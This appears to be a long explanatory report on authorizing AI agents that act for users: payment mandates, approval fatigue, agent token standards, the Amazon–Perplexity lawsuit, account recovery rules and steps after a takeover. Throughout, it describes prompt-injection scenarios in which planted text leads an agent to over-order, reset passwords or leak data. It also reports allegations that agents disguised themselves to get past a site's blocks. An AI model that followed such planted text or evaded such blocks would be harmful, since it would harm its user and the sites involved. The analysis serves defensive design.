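Suppose Ines signs a mandate for forty prints from the photo shop, for at most $30, delivered to her home. If a planted review leads the agent to order four hundred, the order won't match the mandate and the shop can refuse it. If the mandate leaves out the address, the agent could still send the forty prints to a stranger. If it allows purchases from any shop, a fraudulent one could take the $30. The more Ines leaves open, the more the mandate resembles an OAuth grant, and the harder it is to tell from it whether she wanted a particular purchase.

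The shop and the bank can also check the mandate if she later disputes the order. The signature shows what her key signed, but not whether she read it carefully. As with a passkey, she has to see the terms somewhere the agent can't alter them.

A shop may also want to know whom an agent is acting for. On October 19, 2026, Circle and the identity-verification company Proof announced a demonstration of a checkout where, according to Proof, the agent would prove whom it acts for and pay in USDC. PYMNTS's *Circle and Proof Help Businesses Trust AI Agent Transactions* (2026) reports that they planned to show it at Money20/20, a payments conference. Proof also has a protocol already in use, x401, that lets a website verify the person behind an agent.

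This could help a shop trace a fraudulent order to a real person. But a verified identity doesn't by itself show that the person approved the order. If Ines's agent followed planted instructions, the shop could correctly identify her and still charge her for something she didn't want.

### Approval fatigue

Even a well-designed request fails if Ines approves it without reading it. NIST stopped accepting approval by comparing codes because of "authentication fatigue" attacks, which flood people with login prompts. Temoshok and colleagues don't say how often people give in to these attacks.

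An agent can cause similar fatigue without an attacker by asking too often. Suppose Ines wrongly approves 1% of the harmful requests she receives (an invented figure). If each decision is independent, she has a 39% chance of approving at least one of fifty harmful requests, compared with about 3% for three requests. In practice, her error rate would probably rise with the total number of requests, including harmless ones.

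One remedy is number matching, in which the login page shows a number and the user types it into the phone. This makes a stranger's prompt much harder to approve by accident, because the number is on the stranger's screen. NIST doesn't accept letting the user pick the number from a short list, since a user shown three options would guess correctly a third of the time.

Number matching helps less against the user's own agent. The agent started the request, so it can display the number in the chat and ask Ines to enter it. Entering it confirms that the prompt came from her agent, but not that she wants the payment. To decide that, she has to check the amount and payee shown on her phone.

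NIST also recommends limiting how many prompts a service sends between successful logins. For agents, the limit should count refusals across all wordings of the same request. If Ines refuses a payment, the agent shouldn't be able to ask again a minute later with a better explanation. But a stranger who can trigger prompts could use up the limit and block a request she needs.

CIBA has another defense, a secret code that the user must give the application before it can send a prompt. The code works well against strangers but is awkward with an agent, because the application must ask for it every time and may not store it, yet Ines would probably type it into a chat that keeps a history.

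The most useful remedy is to ask for approval less often. An agent should need step-up approval to move money or change who controls an account, but not to compare print sizes or put forty prints in a basket. European payment law similarly lets banks skip the extra check for some small purchases and for recurring payments to a payee the customer has already confirmed.

The same law also treats viewing an account's balance and recent payments as low risk. Reading email can be much riskier, but Ines would soon tire of approving every message her agent opens. A filter or a separate mailbox protects her better.

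## Proposed standards for agents that sign in as themselves

A bank that receives a payment request through CIBA knows which application sent it, but a photo shop usually lacks this information. If Ines's agent orders prints in her browser, the shop can't reliably tell whether she or the agent is clicking, so it has to let both in or keep both out. It can't, for example, let the agent place an order but allow only Ines to change the delivery address.

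Several groups have drafted standards that would let an agent sign in under its own name and show that its owner has given it permission. Websites and AI companies disagree about whether agents should have to identify themselves, and the dispute has reached US courts.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* dates the dispute to November 2024, when Amazon objected to a Perplexity feature that bought goods through Prime accounts that Perplexity managed. According to Amazon's complaint, Perplexity agreed to stop until the companies settled on terms. In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, whose agent shops in the customer's own Amazon account.

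Amazon wants agents that act on users' accounts to identify themselves. Browsers already identify themselves to each site in a line of text called the user-agent string, which could also disclose that an agent is acting. Perplexity chose not to use the string this way for its Comet browser. In a letter of October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) accused the company of disguising Comet as Google Chrome. According to PPC Land, Amazon's complaint also alleges that Comet got around a barrier within 24 hours of Amazon putting it up. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string to get past the barrier.

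Smith (2026) observes in the appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that the label would also have let Amazon keep the agent out. Both sides therefore care a great deal about this one line of text.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that on March 9, 2026 a federal judge barred Perplexity from using agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data the agents had obtained. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order and then threw it out on August 4.

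The central question in the appeal was who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The Comet browser runs on the customer's machine. Its agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but only the browser contacts Amazon. The court concluded that the customer accesses Amazon and that the agent is the customer's tool. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose people to criminal charges for using a shopping agent. They considered Amazon's evidence of security risks weak, partly because none of its expert's examples involved Amazon.com.

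Smith limits the ruling to these facts and these two laws. The ruling may not protect an agent whose browser runs on the AI company's machines, as OpenAI's cloud browser does, because the company's own computers contact the shop. It also leaves Amazon free to regulate agents through its terms of service.

On September 10, the appeals court rejected another request from Amazon and left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The accusation could matter a lot because the court left open whether different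 facts would change the result.

By then Amazon had also begun to block Meta's agent, Muse. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Amazon told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords. Amazon now shows Muse's users a message saying that an unauthorized agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed", so customers who send an agent anyway may themselves be breaking the contract.

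Even if Perplexity labeled its agent, Amazon couldn't rely on the label, because any program can put any text in a user-agent string. The signature on the cloud browser's requests is much harder to fake, but it identifies only the software. A token can identify the software and also show what Ines has allowed it to do.

### A token that names the owner and the agent

OAuth has had a suitable format since 2020, in a standard called token exchange, or RFC 8693. An application gives an authorization server a token that represents the account owner, and can add another that represents the agent. It also states which service it wants to use and which scopes it needs. If the server agrees, it returns a new token. Leaving out some technical fields, a token for Ines's assistant might contain:

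```
{
  "sub": "ines",
  "act": { "sub": "ines-assistant" },
  "scope": "orders:read orders:create",
  "aud": "photo-shop-orders",
  "exp": 1796472000
}
```

The field "sub", short for subject, names the owner, and "act", short for actor, names the agent acting for her. The scope lets the agent read and place orders. The audience, "aud", is the only service that should accept the token, so her bank would refuse it. The token expires at noon UTC on December 5, 2026, which "exp" gives in seconds since the start of 1970. The server signs the token, so the shop would detect a change to any field.

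RFC 8693 also lets a server leave out "act". The shop then sees only Ines, and the agent is impersonating her. If the server includes the field, the shop can record that the agent ordered the prints. It can stop the agent from changing the delivery address and still let Ines change it in her browser. If the agent misbehaves, the shop can block it without blocking her.

The token doesn't show whether the agent has understood her. If she asked for forty prints and the agent ordered four hundred, the order would carry the same valid token.

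### Adding a second agent

Suppose the assistant asks another company's parcel-tracking agent to find out when the prints will arrive. The tracker has to read the order but has no reason to place one. The assistant therefore asks the server to exchange its token for a narrower one:

```
{
  "sub": "ines",
  "act": {
    "sub": "parcel-tracker",
    "act": { "sub": "ines-assistant" }
  },
  "scope": "orders:read",
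  "aud": "photo-shop-orders",
  "exp": 1796470200
}
```

The outer "act" names the agent acting now, and the inner one names the agent that passed on the permission. Ines is still the owner. The tracker can't place orders, and its token expires at 11:30, half an hour before the assistant's. Under RFC 8693, the shop should base its decision on the owner, the current agent and the token's other main fields. The names of earlier agents are there only for information.

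Authority shrinks properly when the tracker can take only actions that the assistant can also take, and the tracker's token expires no later than the assistant's. If the tracker brings in a third agent, the same rule limits that agent to actions the tracker can take. However long the chain gets, its last agent can't do anything that Ines didn't allow the first one to do.

RFC 8693 leaves such limits to the server's policy. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) makes them compulsory. The server must refuse a wider scope, a broader choice of services or a later expiry time, and it must tie the new token to a key held by the receiving agent. Kumar also recommends a maximum length for chains and a way to cancel every token derived from one approval.

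Suppose a courier's web page contains planted text that misleads the tracker. The tracker could leak Ines's order, including her home address, until 11:30, but it couldn't order anything. However, the rule covers only this chain of tokens. If Ines has also given the tracker her shop password, a narrow token doesn't limit what the tracker can do with that password.

### The drafts and their supporters

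The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes OAuth and many of the internet's other technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, so an individual draft has only its authors' support. A draft expires after six months unless its authors replace it. When an IETF working group adopts a draft, the group takes over its development but can still change or drop it.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) has got furthest. Its six authors work for OpenAI, Okta, Amazon Web Services, Ping Identity, Zscaler and Defakto Security. The IETF's WIMSE working group, which deals with how pieces of software prove their identity to each other, has since adopted the paper, and the successor draft is called draft-ietf-wimse-aims.

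The July version combines existing standards and proposes no new protocol. Every agent gets a unique identifier and credentials, preferably short-lived, that are tied to a cryptographic key. The model must never have access to these credentials, which is the principle behind a credential broker. The owner grants access through the usual OAuth flow, ideally after logging in with a passkey.

Before an agent can take a sensitive action, the authorization server has to turn the owner's "yes" in the chat into an actual permission, for example through CIBA. Otherwise, an agent could gain access just by reporting that its owner agreed. Services must also keep logs that show the agent, the owner, the requested action and the decision. With such logs, Ines and the shop could settle who ordered the four hundred prints.

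Kasselman and colleagues leave open how software should translate a request in ordinary language into a list of permissions. If Ines asks her agent to "sort out the holiday photos", the software has to determine whether this includes buying prints. Planted text could influence the result before the agent requests any token. Kasselman and colleagues also acknowledge that CIBA doesn't fit well when an agent needs approval in the middle of a task.

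*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, 2026) proposes much finer control than scopes allow. A token carries or points to a policy, a small set of rules written in a programming language. A policy might let an agent add items to a shopping basket only if they cost $50 or less, and the shop would check it on every request. The token can also contain a signed record of what the owner saw on the consent screen, what she clicked and when.

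When one agent passes authority to another, both the first agent and the authorization server sign the handover. The server must also check that the new policy allows no more than the old one. Comparing short lists of scopes is easy, but comparing policies with many conditions can be difficult, and an error could give the second agent more authority than the old policy allowed. A service that wanted all the framework's features would also have to implement four companion specifications.

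Kumar, who works for Orchestrum Technologies, instead proposes fewer options and no new token fields. Each token works at only one service and only with the agent's key. The consent screen must name the agent and its developer, and explain the requested access, its consequences and how long it lasts. An automated rule may refuse or narrow a request but can't approve one for the owner. This would help prevent an agent from approving its own access, provided the service requires more than a session cookie to show that the owner is present. Kumar describes the accompanying software, Grantex, as an incomplete implementation.

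Much of this builds on proposals from 2025. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a research paper by South and colleagues, proposes adding two tokens to OpenID Connect, a widely used login standard based on OAuth. One token describes the agent, and the other records what its user has delegated. Another proposal, *OpenID Connect for Agents*, adds fields for details such as the agent's model and provider. It came from an individual author, not from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect. An OAuth draft by two authors at the software company WSO2 covers agents acting on behalf of users. Under this draft, the application identifies the agent before the user sees the consent screen, so that the approval applies to that agent.

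| Proposal | Main addition | Supporters | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasselman and colleagues | Agent identities built from existing standards | Authors at six companies, including OpenAI, Okta and AWS | Adopted by an IETF working group |
| Liu and colleagues | Detailed policies and signed records of consent | Authors at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta | Individual draft, first version (July 2026) |
| Kumar | Strict rules for consent, keys and handovers | One author at Orchestrum Technologies | Individual draft, third version (August 2026) |
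| OAuth draft for agents acting on behalf of users | The agent's name at the consent step | Two authors at WSO2 | Individual draft (2025) |
| South and colleagues | Separate tokens for the agent and the delegation | Academic and other researchers | Research paper (2025) |
| OpenID Connect for Agents | Fields that describe the agent | One author | Independent proposal (2025) |

The OpenID Foundation published a white paper on agent identity in October 2025, and in February 2026 NIST asked for comments on a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. Neither document is a standard. The FIDO Alliance's work on AP2 and Verifiable Intent concerns payments more than ordinary logins.

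The three drafts from 2026 put the agent's name in different places. Kasselman and colleagues use the field "client_id", which OAuth already uses for the application's identifier. Liu and colleagues use "act". Kumar requires "client_id" in every token and adds "act" when an agent acts as a separate party. A shop that looked only for "act" could therefore mistake some agents for ordinary applications, and "client_id" alone doesn't show whether an application contains an AI model. If services are to treat agents differently from other software, the authors will have to agree on how to identify them.

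### What happens when the agent uses a reset link

Suppose the photo shop adopts one of these standards and issues Ines's agent a token for orders that doesn't allow password changes. The shop's "Forgot password?" page is still open to everyone, and the agent can still read her mail. If planted text led the agent to reset the password and log in on the ordinary page, the shop would record the visit as Ines's.

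None of the three 2026 drafts sets rules for recovering the owner's account, adding an authenticator to it or changing its recovery address. Some of the same words appear in them with other meanings:

| Draft | Closest mention | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Kasselman and colleagues | Issuing and renewing credentials | The agent's own credentials |
| Liu and colleagues | Linking a user's identities at two services | Finding the right account for a token |
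| Kumar | "Recovery" and "enrollment" | A lost reply while renewing a token, and the agent's keys |

Kumar's recovery procedure deals with a connection that fails just after the server has replaced a refresh token. The application can ask the server for the same reply again, preferably within 300 seconds. This can keep an agent from losing its access, but the procedure doesn't cover owners who have lost access to their accounts.

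A few provisions would help indirectly. If a service followed the advice of Kasselman and colleagues and required a passkey before consent, someone who had only reset Ines's password couldn't approve a new agent unless the service also let him add his own passkey. The kind of policy Liu and colleagues propose could forbid changes to a recovery address, but only for requests that arrive with the agent's token.

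Kasselman and colleagues also suggest that services exchange security warnings. RISC, one of the formats they mention, has a message for reporting that an account's recovery information has changed, though they don't discuss that use.

The drafts could easily go further and forbid agents' tokens from being used to change a password, an authenticator or a recovery address, since the server already knows which tokens belong to agents. That would stop an agent from making these changes with its own token, but a reset link requires no token, so it needs separate rules. Those rules may reasonably fall outside a token standard. A service that adopts the standard still needs them, or its new protections will be easy to avoid.

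Agent tokens could also reduce the need to share a mailbox. At present, Ines's agent may read her mail just to find out when her prints will arrive. If it could ask the shop directly, she could disconnect the mailbox, and the agent would no longer have access to her reset links. Many shops would have to support this, since a single shop that only sends updates by email is enough reason to keep the mailbox connected.

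### Are new standards necessary?

OAuth can already name an agent, limit its access, set an expiry time and tie a token to a key, so one could fairly question whether agents need anything more. The drafts largely support this doubt. Kasselman and colleagues warn that separate groups keep reinventing existing mechanisms, and Kumar writes that the special features of agents "do not justify replacing OAuth".

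They argue that OAuth offers too many choices. Two services can both follow it even if one issues a bearer token for a whole mailbox and the other issues a key-bound token for a single order. A profile, a document that fixes these choices for a particular use, makes the safer combination the normal one and lets different companies' software work together.

This is a good argument for a short profile, but a weaker one for new policy languages and layers of signatures, which give developers more chances to make mistakes. The hardest problems here are interpreting what Ines asked for and protecting account recovery, and neither is caused by a missing token field.

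### Can a dominant platform use the name to shut an agent out?

Perplexity objects that Amazon would use labels against a competitor. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025. According to Jones Day, Perplexity says the suit is meant to suppress a product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling. Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, reports Perplexity's claim that Amazon wants to "bombard" shoppers with ads. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product may not be influenced by the ads it encounters.

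Amazon replies that an intermediary should act openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. In a passage Constantin quotes, it compares such intermediaries to food delivery apps. The comparison is partly apt, because a restaurant may have to deal with an angry customer if an app sends it a wrong order. But a delivery app usually orders through its own arrangement with the restaurant, while Ines's agent uses her existing account.

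Recent events support Perplexity's fear that sites would soon block agents that identify themselves. Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping agent and plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). OpenAI's cloud browser already signs its requests, so sites can recognize and refuse it more easily. Writing for the appeals court, Smith also sided with Perplexity on the public interest, reasoning that banning its agent would give shoppers fewer options and needlessly hold back a young technology.

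Some of the proposals' benefits don't require the shop to know which company made the agent. A token could identify an agent as acting for Ines without naming its maker, and the shop could still block the agent's access to her delivery address. But a shop that wanted to exclude every outside agent could refuse all such tokens, so leaving out the maker would protect only against shops favoring some companies' agents over others. No token format can make a shop accept agents. If lawmakers or courts want customers to have the right to use agents, they will have to establish it separately and decide which security grounds still justify a refusal.

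### What a chain of agents reveals

Suppose Ines has an agent that manages her fertility treatment, and it asks her shopping agent to order a thermometer. The shop's token might then list both agents, and the shop could learn from the first agent's name alone that she is having fertility treatment, which she hasn't told her family.

Liu and colleagues recognize this risk. A chain can reveal relationships between agents, and identifiers that stay the same across services make it easier to link a person's activities. The signed consent record can reveal even more, since it may contain a plain description of a medical or financial request, and every service that logs the token may keep a copy. Liu and colleagues recommend using a different identifier for the owner at each service, including as little personal detail as possible in the record, and shortening the chain where the service doesn't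 need all of it.

Another remedy is to give the shop an opaque token, a random string that means nothing by itself. The shop asks the authorization server what the token allows, and the server returns only the necessary details. Kasselman and colleagues prefer this method where a service needs to limit what a token reveals. The method moves some of the privacy problem to the server, whose operator can see when and where the agent uses each token.

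These measures conflict with Kasselman and colleagues' wish for operators to be able to reconstruct everything an agent did, including the steps in between. For Ines's thermometer, a sensible compromise would be to keep the full chain at the authorization server and show the shop only the agent that placed the order. The shop would lose little, since under RFC 8693 the earlier agents shouldn't affect its decision. After a fraud, an investigator could still get the rest of the chain from the server for as long as the server keeps it.

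### Why would a website adopt this?

To let agents sign in as themselves, a small photo shop would have to run or rent an authorization server, define scopes, change its order system and train staff to handle disputes about agents. In return, it would get orders it already receives through agents using customers' browsers. A large shop may have the engineers for this but prefer that customers see its ads. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon's fight with Meta*, considers it an open question whether the big platforms will agree on any rules for agents.

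AI companies have a similar problem. If a site blocks agents, an agent that identifies itself loses the customer's order to one that doesn't. As long as agents can pass as people, each company has a reason to wait until its competitors' agents identify themselves.

Liu and colleagues let organizations start small, even with tokens that an administrator sets up in advance and identities that agents create for themselves, so that a first version is easy to build. But a self-created identity shows only that the same key is in use as last time, not who runs the agent, so the shop gains little until it moves to a stronger form of identity.

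Sites also save time and money. Amazon's employees spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet, and the district judge put the cost at significantly more than $5,000. Recognizing a signed token takes much less work than guessing from mouse movements and network addresses whether a visitor is an agent. A shop could also resolve a complaint about four hundred prints faster if its records showed who had placed the order.

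Services that already offer OAuth and sell to businesses are the most likely to adopt these standards early, because their customers want to know what each agent did and can require a record of it in their contracts. Ines has much less influence over a photo shop. Her agent will probably keep using her browser there for some time, and the shop will keep recording the agent's orders as hers.

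## Recovery rules and removing access after a takeover

None of the proposed standards for agents covers recovering the owner's account, so services still rely on rules written for people. NIST's rules specify exactly what counts as proof, which makes it possible to check whether an agent that can read Ines's mail, messages and files could complete each recovery method.

### NIST's four recovery methods

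Temoshok and colleagues recognize four ways to restore an account:

- **A saved code.** The service issues it at sign-up, and the owner keeps it offline, for example on paper. It contains at least 64 random bits, far more than a login code, and the service replaces it after use.
- **An issued code.** The service sends a code or link to an address it has already confirmed. The code lasts at most 10 minutes by text or phone call, 24 hours by email, and 21 days by post within the contiguous United States (30 days elsewhere).
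- **A recovery contact.** A trusted person receives the code and passes it on. It may last 24 hours longer than an ordinary issued code.
- **Repeated identity proofing.** The service checks the owner's identity again, for example against official documents. This works only if it checked her identity before.

The stronger an account's login, the more its recovery requires:

| Strongest login the account allows | What recovery requires |
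|---|---|
| One factor (AAL1) | One code from any of the first three methods |
| Two factors (AAL2) | Two codes from different methods; or one code and an authenticator that still works; or repeated identity proofing |
| Two factors, with a key that can't leave its hardware (AAL3) | The same as AAL2, unless the service first checked the owner in person at NIST's highest level. It must then match her against the biometric it recorded that day |

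A texted code and an emailed code would not count as different methods, because the service issues both.

Every recovery must also trigger a notice. The service must support at least two notification addresses per account and notify all of them, although it can usually skip postal ones. It must send a letter for any AAL3 recovery, and also when the only non-postal address on record is the one that received the recovery code. A photo shop that followed this rule would email Ines her reset link and send a warning letter to her home. Her agent couldn't delete the letter, though it might arrive days too late.

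### Recovery should not be weaker than login

An account is only as secure as its weakest method of access, so recovery should be at least as hard as login. NIST's rules don't fully achieve this, because they reject emailed codes for login but appear to accept a password and an emailed code for recovery under the second option for AAL2 accounts. Someone who knew Ines's password and could get her agent to pass on a code would meet the standard for recovery but not for login.

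Stricter recovery rules can also lock out the account's real owner. Suppose a fire destroys Ines's phone, laptop and printed codes, and her mailbox accepts only a passkey that was on the phone. A service that never verified her identity has no earlier record to check her against. She would need a recovery contact she had already named or another method designed by the service, which NIST permits after a documented risk analysis. If she has neither, she loses the account. NIST mainly addresses this risk through preparation, saying that services should encourage customers to keep at least two separate authenticators. Ines could also leave a printed code at her sister's house.

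### Testing the methods against an agent

The table assumes that the agent can read everything in Ines's mailbox, messages and files, and that someone has misled it.

| Method | Can the agent obtain what it needs? | What would keep it safe |
|---|---|---|
| Saved code | Only if she photographed it or typed it into a file | Keeping it on paper |
| Code by email | Yes | A mailbox the agent can't read |
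| Code by text | Yes | A phone whose messages the agent can't read |
| Code by post | No, unless she scans her letters | Keeping letters out of her files |
| Recovery contact | Yes, if the contact writes the code in a message | Passing it on by voice |
| Repeated identity proofing | It may find a passport scan but can't attend in person | A check that needs more than a document |

Emailed codes can remain valid for up to 24 hours, so even an agent that reads mail only when Ines asks could easily come across one that still works.

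NIST's AAL2 rule, which requires two different methods, doesn't necessarily help either. If Ines keeps a photo of her saved code, the agent can find it in her files and then find an issued code in her mailbox. The two codes would satisfy the rule, even though she had given the same agent access to both places. To protect her, at least one of the codes has to be somewhere the agent can't read.

A recovery contact is a good choice for this, provided the contact talks to Ines. With Apple's version, the contact obtains a code for her but has no access to her account. With Google's version, according to *Add, manage & use recovery contacts*, the person recovering the account sees a number to share with the contact, who has to pick it from three on their own device. The number expires after 15 minutes. An agent that can send mail might forward the number in Ines's name, or the contact might guess.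 A phone call would solve both problems if the contact knows her voice and calls a number they already had.

Services can't see where a customer reads her mail. They could let her mark a mailbox as shared with an agent, and then stop sending recovery codes there.

### Waiting periods

A delay between a recovery request and its result gives the owner time to object, but only if she learns of the request. Suppose, for illustration, that Ines has a 20% chance of missing a notice in any one place. If notices go to three places and her chances of missing them are independent, she has a 0.8% chance of missing all three. If her agent can delete the notices in two of those places, that chance could rise to 20%.

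Google, Microsoft and Apple all use delays, though they work quite differently.

A new recovery phone number can take up to seven days to take effect, according to Google's *Set up recovery options*. Google may also send codes to the old recovery details for seven days after a change, so an intruder who replaces Ines's number doesn't lock her out immediately. Recovery requests that seem unusual can be delayed by 6 hours to 30 days, according to Google's *Learn why your account recovery request is delayed*. Google notifies the owner during the wait and cancels the request if she logs in. If Google decides the request is genuine, it emails a reset link that lasts seven days. Ines's agent should have no more access to that link than to any other reset link.

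Microsoft restricts an account for 30 days after someone replaces all of its security details, and sends notices to the old ones. Microsoft's *What does “Security info change is still pending” mean?* explains that nobody can change the password during this time, but whoever is logged in can still open Outlook.com unless the account had two-factor verification. The delay helps Ines keep ownership of her mailbox, but without two-factor verification, an intruder could spend the 30 days reading her mail and resetting the passwords on her other accounts.

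Apple makes people wait "several days or more" to recover an account if they have no trusted device and can't supply the usual proof. According to Apple's *If you forgot your password and can’t sign in*, activity on a device that is already signed in cancels the recovery request. This helps protect Ines if a stranger requests recovery while she is still using her phone. But an intruder with one of her signed-in devices might cancel a request she made herself, and an agent still running on her Mac might do so by accident.

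These delays are hard on people who really are locked out. In *Apple ID recovery shows 6-day timer and no SMS received* (2026), a thread on Apple's user forum, someone who had been through the process says the wait can be, for example, 3, 6 or 27 days, and that Apple's support staff can't shorten it.

Delays can also protect the intruder. Microsoft waits 30 days before deleting a sign-in method that an owner has removed, and the method still works until then, according to Microsoft's *What does "Scheduled for removal" mean?* In *Why do I need to wait a month*, Balaji VG (2026) complains of having to wait a month to remove a hacker's email address after recovering the account. The hacker had apparently removed the owner's details without waiting.

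A better rule would delay the removal of a method that has been on the account for years, but let an owner who proves her identity with one of those older methods immediately remove one added last week. NIST's rules partly support this approach. NIST tells services to cancel a compromised authenticator promptly, reasoning that failing to cancel one usually does more harm than canceling one by mistake. It also recommends letting an owner report a lost or stolen authenticator with just one factor. An agent could misuse such a report to lock Ines out for a while, but that is much less serious than giving her account to a stranger.

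### No recovery changes from an agent's session

A service should refuse to change recovery details or add an authenticator when an agent controls the session. NIST says that an access token doesn't show that the account owner is present, since the token can remain valid long after the owner has left. The same is true of a session cookie when an agent is using the browser.

Since a service often can't tell who is using the account, it should require fresh proof from Ines for every such change, ideally a passkey unlocked by a fingerprint or PIN on a device the agent doesn't control.

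Apple has a similar protection for stolen phones. *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* describes a setting that requires a face or fingerprint scan, a one-hour wait and a second scan before anyone can change the Apple Account password or recovery contact on the phone. By default, these steps apply only away from familiar places such as home, but the owner can apply them everywhere. While the protection is on, nobody, including an agent in a browser, can change either one on Apple's account website.

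### A passkey that outlasts the password

An intruder who gets into an account for even a minute may leave behind another way in. Abnormal's *iAuthFlow v2 Enrolls Google Passkeys That Survive Password Resets* (2026) describes a phishing kit that automates this. A seller on a Russian-language crime forum offers the kit for $10,000 and charges separately for extra modules.

The victim sees an imitation of Google's login page, while the phishing kit passes everything they type to a real Google page in a browser on the attacker's server. A successful login gives that browser access to the victim's account. The kit keeps the victim waiting on a "verification" page while it registers a passkey that the attacker controls. In the seller's recorded demonstration, this took six seconds. The owner later changed the password, which ended the attacker's session, but the attacker got back into the mailbox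 with the new passkey.

The test account already had its own passkey, but that didn't help because Google also accepted a code from an authenticator app, and the victim used the code instead.

Abnormal, which sells email security, based its analysis on the seller's videos and posts and did not reproduce the attack. Google's defenses could also interfere with it. Google's *Sign in with a passkey instead of a password* says a new passkey may not work for login for the first seven days. Google also disables passkeys it finds suspicious and gives the owner 30 days to confirm them. Abnormal doesn't say how long the demonstration waited between the two logins, so it's unclear whether the seven-day wait applied.

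Attackers can use the same general method without this kit. Okta's *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* describes callers who persuade employees that they need to register a new passkey. While an employee follows the steps on a fake page, the caller registers a different passkey in the employee's Microsoft account.

Neither attack requires an AI agent, but an agent that enters a code on a fake login page gives the attacker the same few seconds, and Ines may not be watching when it happens.

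### What else survives a password change

Changing a Google password removes some, but not all, existing access to the account. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* explains that Google cancels the access and refresh tokens that let applications access mail. Google's *Sign in with app passwords* covers app passwords, which let older programs into an account without a second factor. Notebookcheck summarizes the rules for other sessions and grants.

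| What an intruder may have | After the owner changes her Google password | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Open sessions | Google ends most of them, except on devices used to verify her identity, some devices running third-party apps, and linked smart-home devices | Notebookcheck |
| Refresh tokens | Tokens for mail stop working, but those only for services such as Drive or Calendar continue | Google, Notebookcheck |
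| App passwords | Google cancels them | Google |
| Forwarding rules and filters | Someone has to delete them | Abnormal |
| An added recovery address | It stays unless the owner removes it or Google finds it suspicious | Abnormal, Google |
| A new passkey | It stays unless the owner removes it or Google finds it suspicious | Abnormal, Google |
| An agent's connectors | A Gmail connector stops, but a Calendar connector continues | Follows from the rule for tokens |
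| An agent's memory | It stays | Follows from its being stored by the AI company |

There are exceptions even for mail. Programs built with Apps Script, Google's scripting tool, keep their access, and a mail program that is already connected may continue for about an hour.

The last two rows are easy to overlook. When the Gmail connector stops working, Ines may reconnect it. If someone has planted instructions in the agent's memory, as Radware did in its demonstration, the agent can follow them again with renewed access to her mail.

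### What to do after a takeover

Suppose Ines finds an order at the photo shop that she didn't place, along with a reset email that her agent opened. Her first thought may be to change the shop password, but anyone who can still read her mail could reset it again. A safer order is:

1. **Pause the agent**, using a device it doesn't control. She should stop its background tasks and close any browser it operates, or it may read the codes she is about to request. She should keep its history for now, because it may show what the agent opened and when.
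2. **Secure the mailbox.** She changes its password and deletes any forwarding rules and filters she doesn't recognize.
3. **Check recovery details.** She looks through the phone numbers, addresses, contacts, passkeys and security keys on the mail account and removes any that aren't hers. NIST requires services to record when a customer added each authenticator, which would make an intruder's easier to spot if the service shows her the date.
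4. **End all other sessions**, including any in the agent's cloud browser. She then repeats step 3, since an intruder who was still logged in could have added something in the meantime.
5. **Revoke OAuth grants** at the mail provider. Switching off a connector in the agent's settings may leave the grant in place.
6. **Secure the dependent accounts**, starting with those that open others. The agent's own account comes first. Ines ends its sessions, checks its connectors and deletes any memories she doesn't recognize. The code hosting site, the work chat and the shop follow. She should check the bank too, particularly if the agent could read her texts.

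If the intruder has locked her out of the mailbox, she may have to wait days to recover it. Meanwhile, she can protect her other accounts if the intruder hasn't changed their passwords too. For example, she can log in to the shop with her password and have its recovery messages sent to a different mailbox.

The account owner should reconnect the agent only at the end of the recovery, and with less access than before. If she can't work out how someone misled the agent, she has no reason to expect that it won't happen again.

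### Security signals between services

Ines has to do most of this by hand, one service at a time. Services could do some of this work by warning each other. The Shared Signals Framework provides a standard way to send such warnings, and two companion standards define what they contain. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes to a session, and Risk Incident Sharing and Coordination (RISC) covers changes to the security of an account. OpenID Foundation (2025) announced the final versions of all three in September 2025.

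Suppose Ines's mail provider detects that someone has hijacked her account. It could use RISC to tell her agent's company, which could pause the agent and suspend its connectors within seconds. If the provider only ended a suspicious session, it could report that through CAEP, and the agent's company could log her out and ask her to log in again.

Google offers consumers a service called Cross-Account Protection, which can notify participating apps when someone hacks an account, when Google suspends it, or when its owner is signed out of her devices. The app can then sign her out too. Ines can see which of her connected apps take part by looking for a badge on Google's list of connections.

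The public evidence suggests that adoption is still limited. Tulshibagwale (2025), in *Why CAEP matters now*, names Google, Apple, IBM, Jamf, Okta and SailPoint among the companies adopting the standards. He co-chairs the group that develops them and is chief technology officer of SGNL, which sells products based on them. The OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025) reports a test of eight implementations, two of them from SGNL. Google's passed only as a sender of warnings. Most of these companies sell to businesses, and neither source shows how many ordinary websites act on the warnings.

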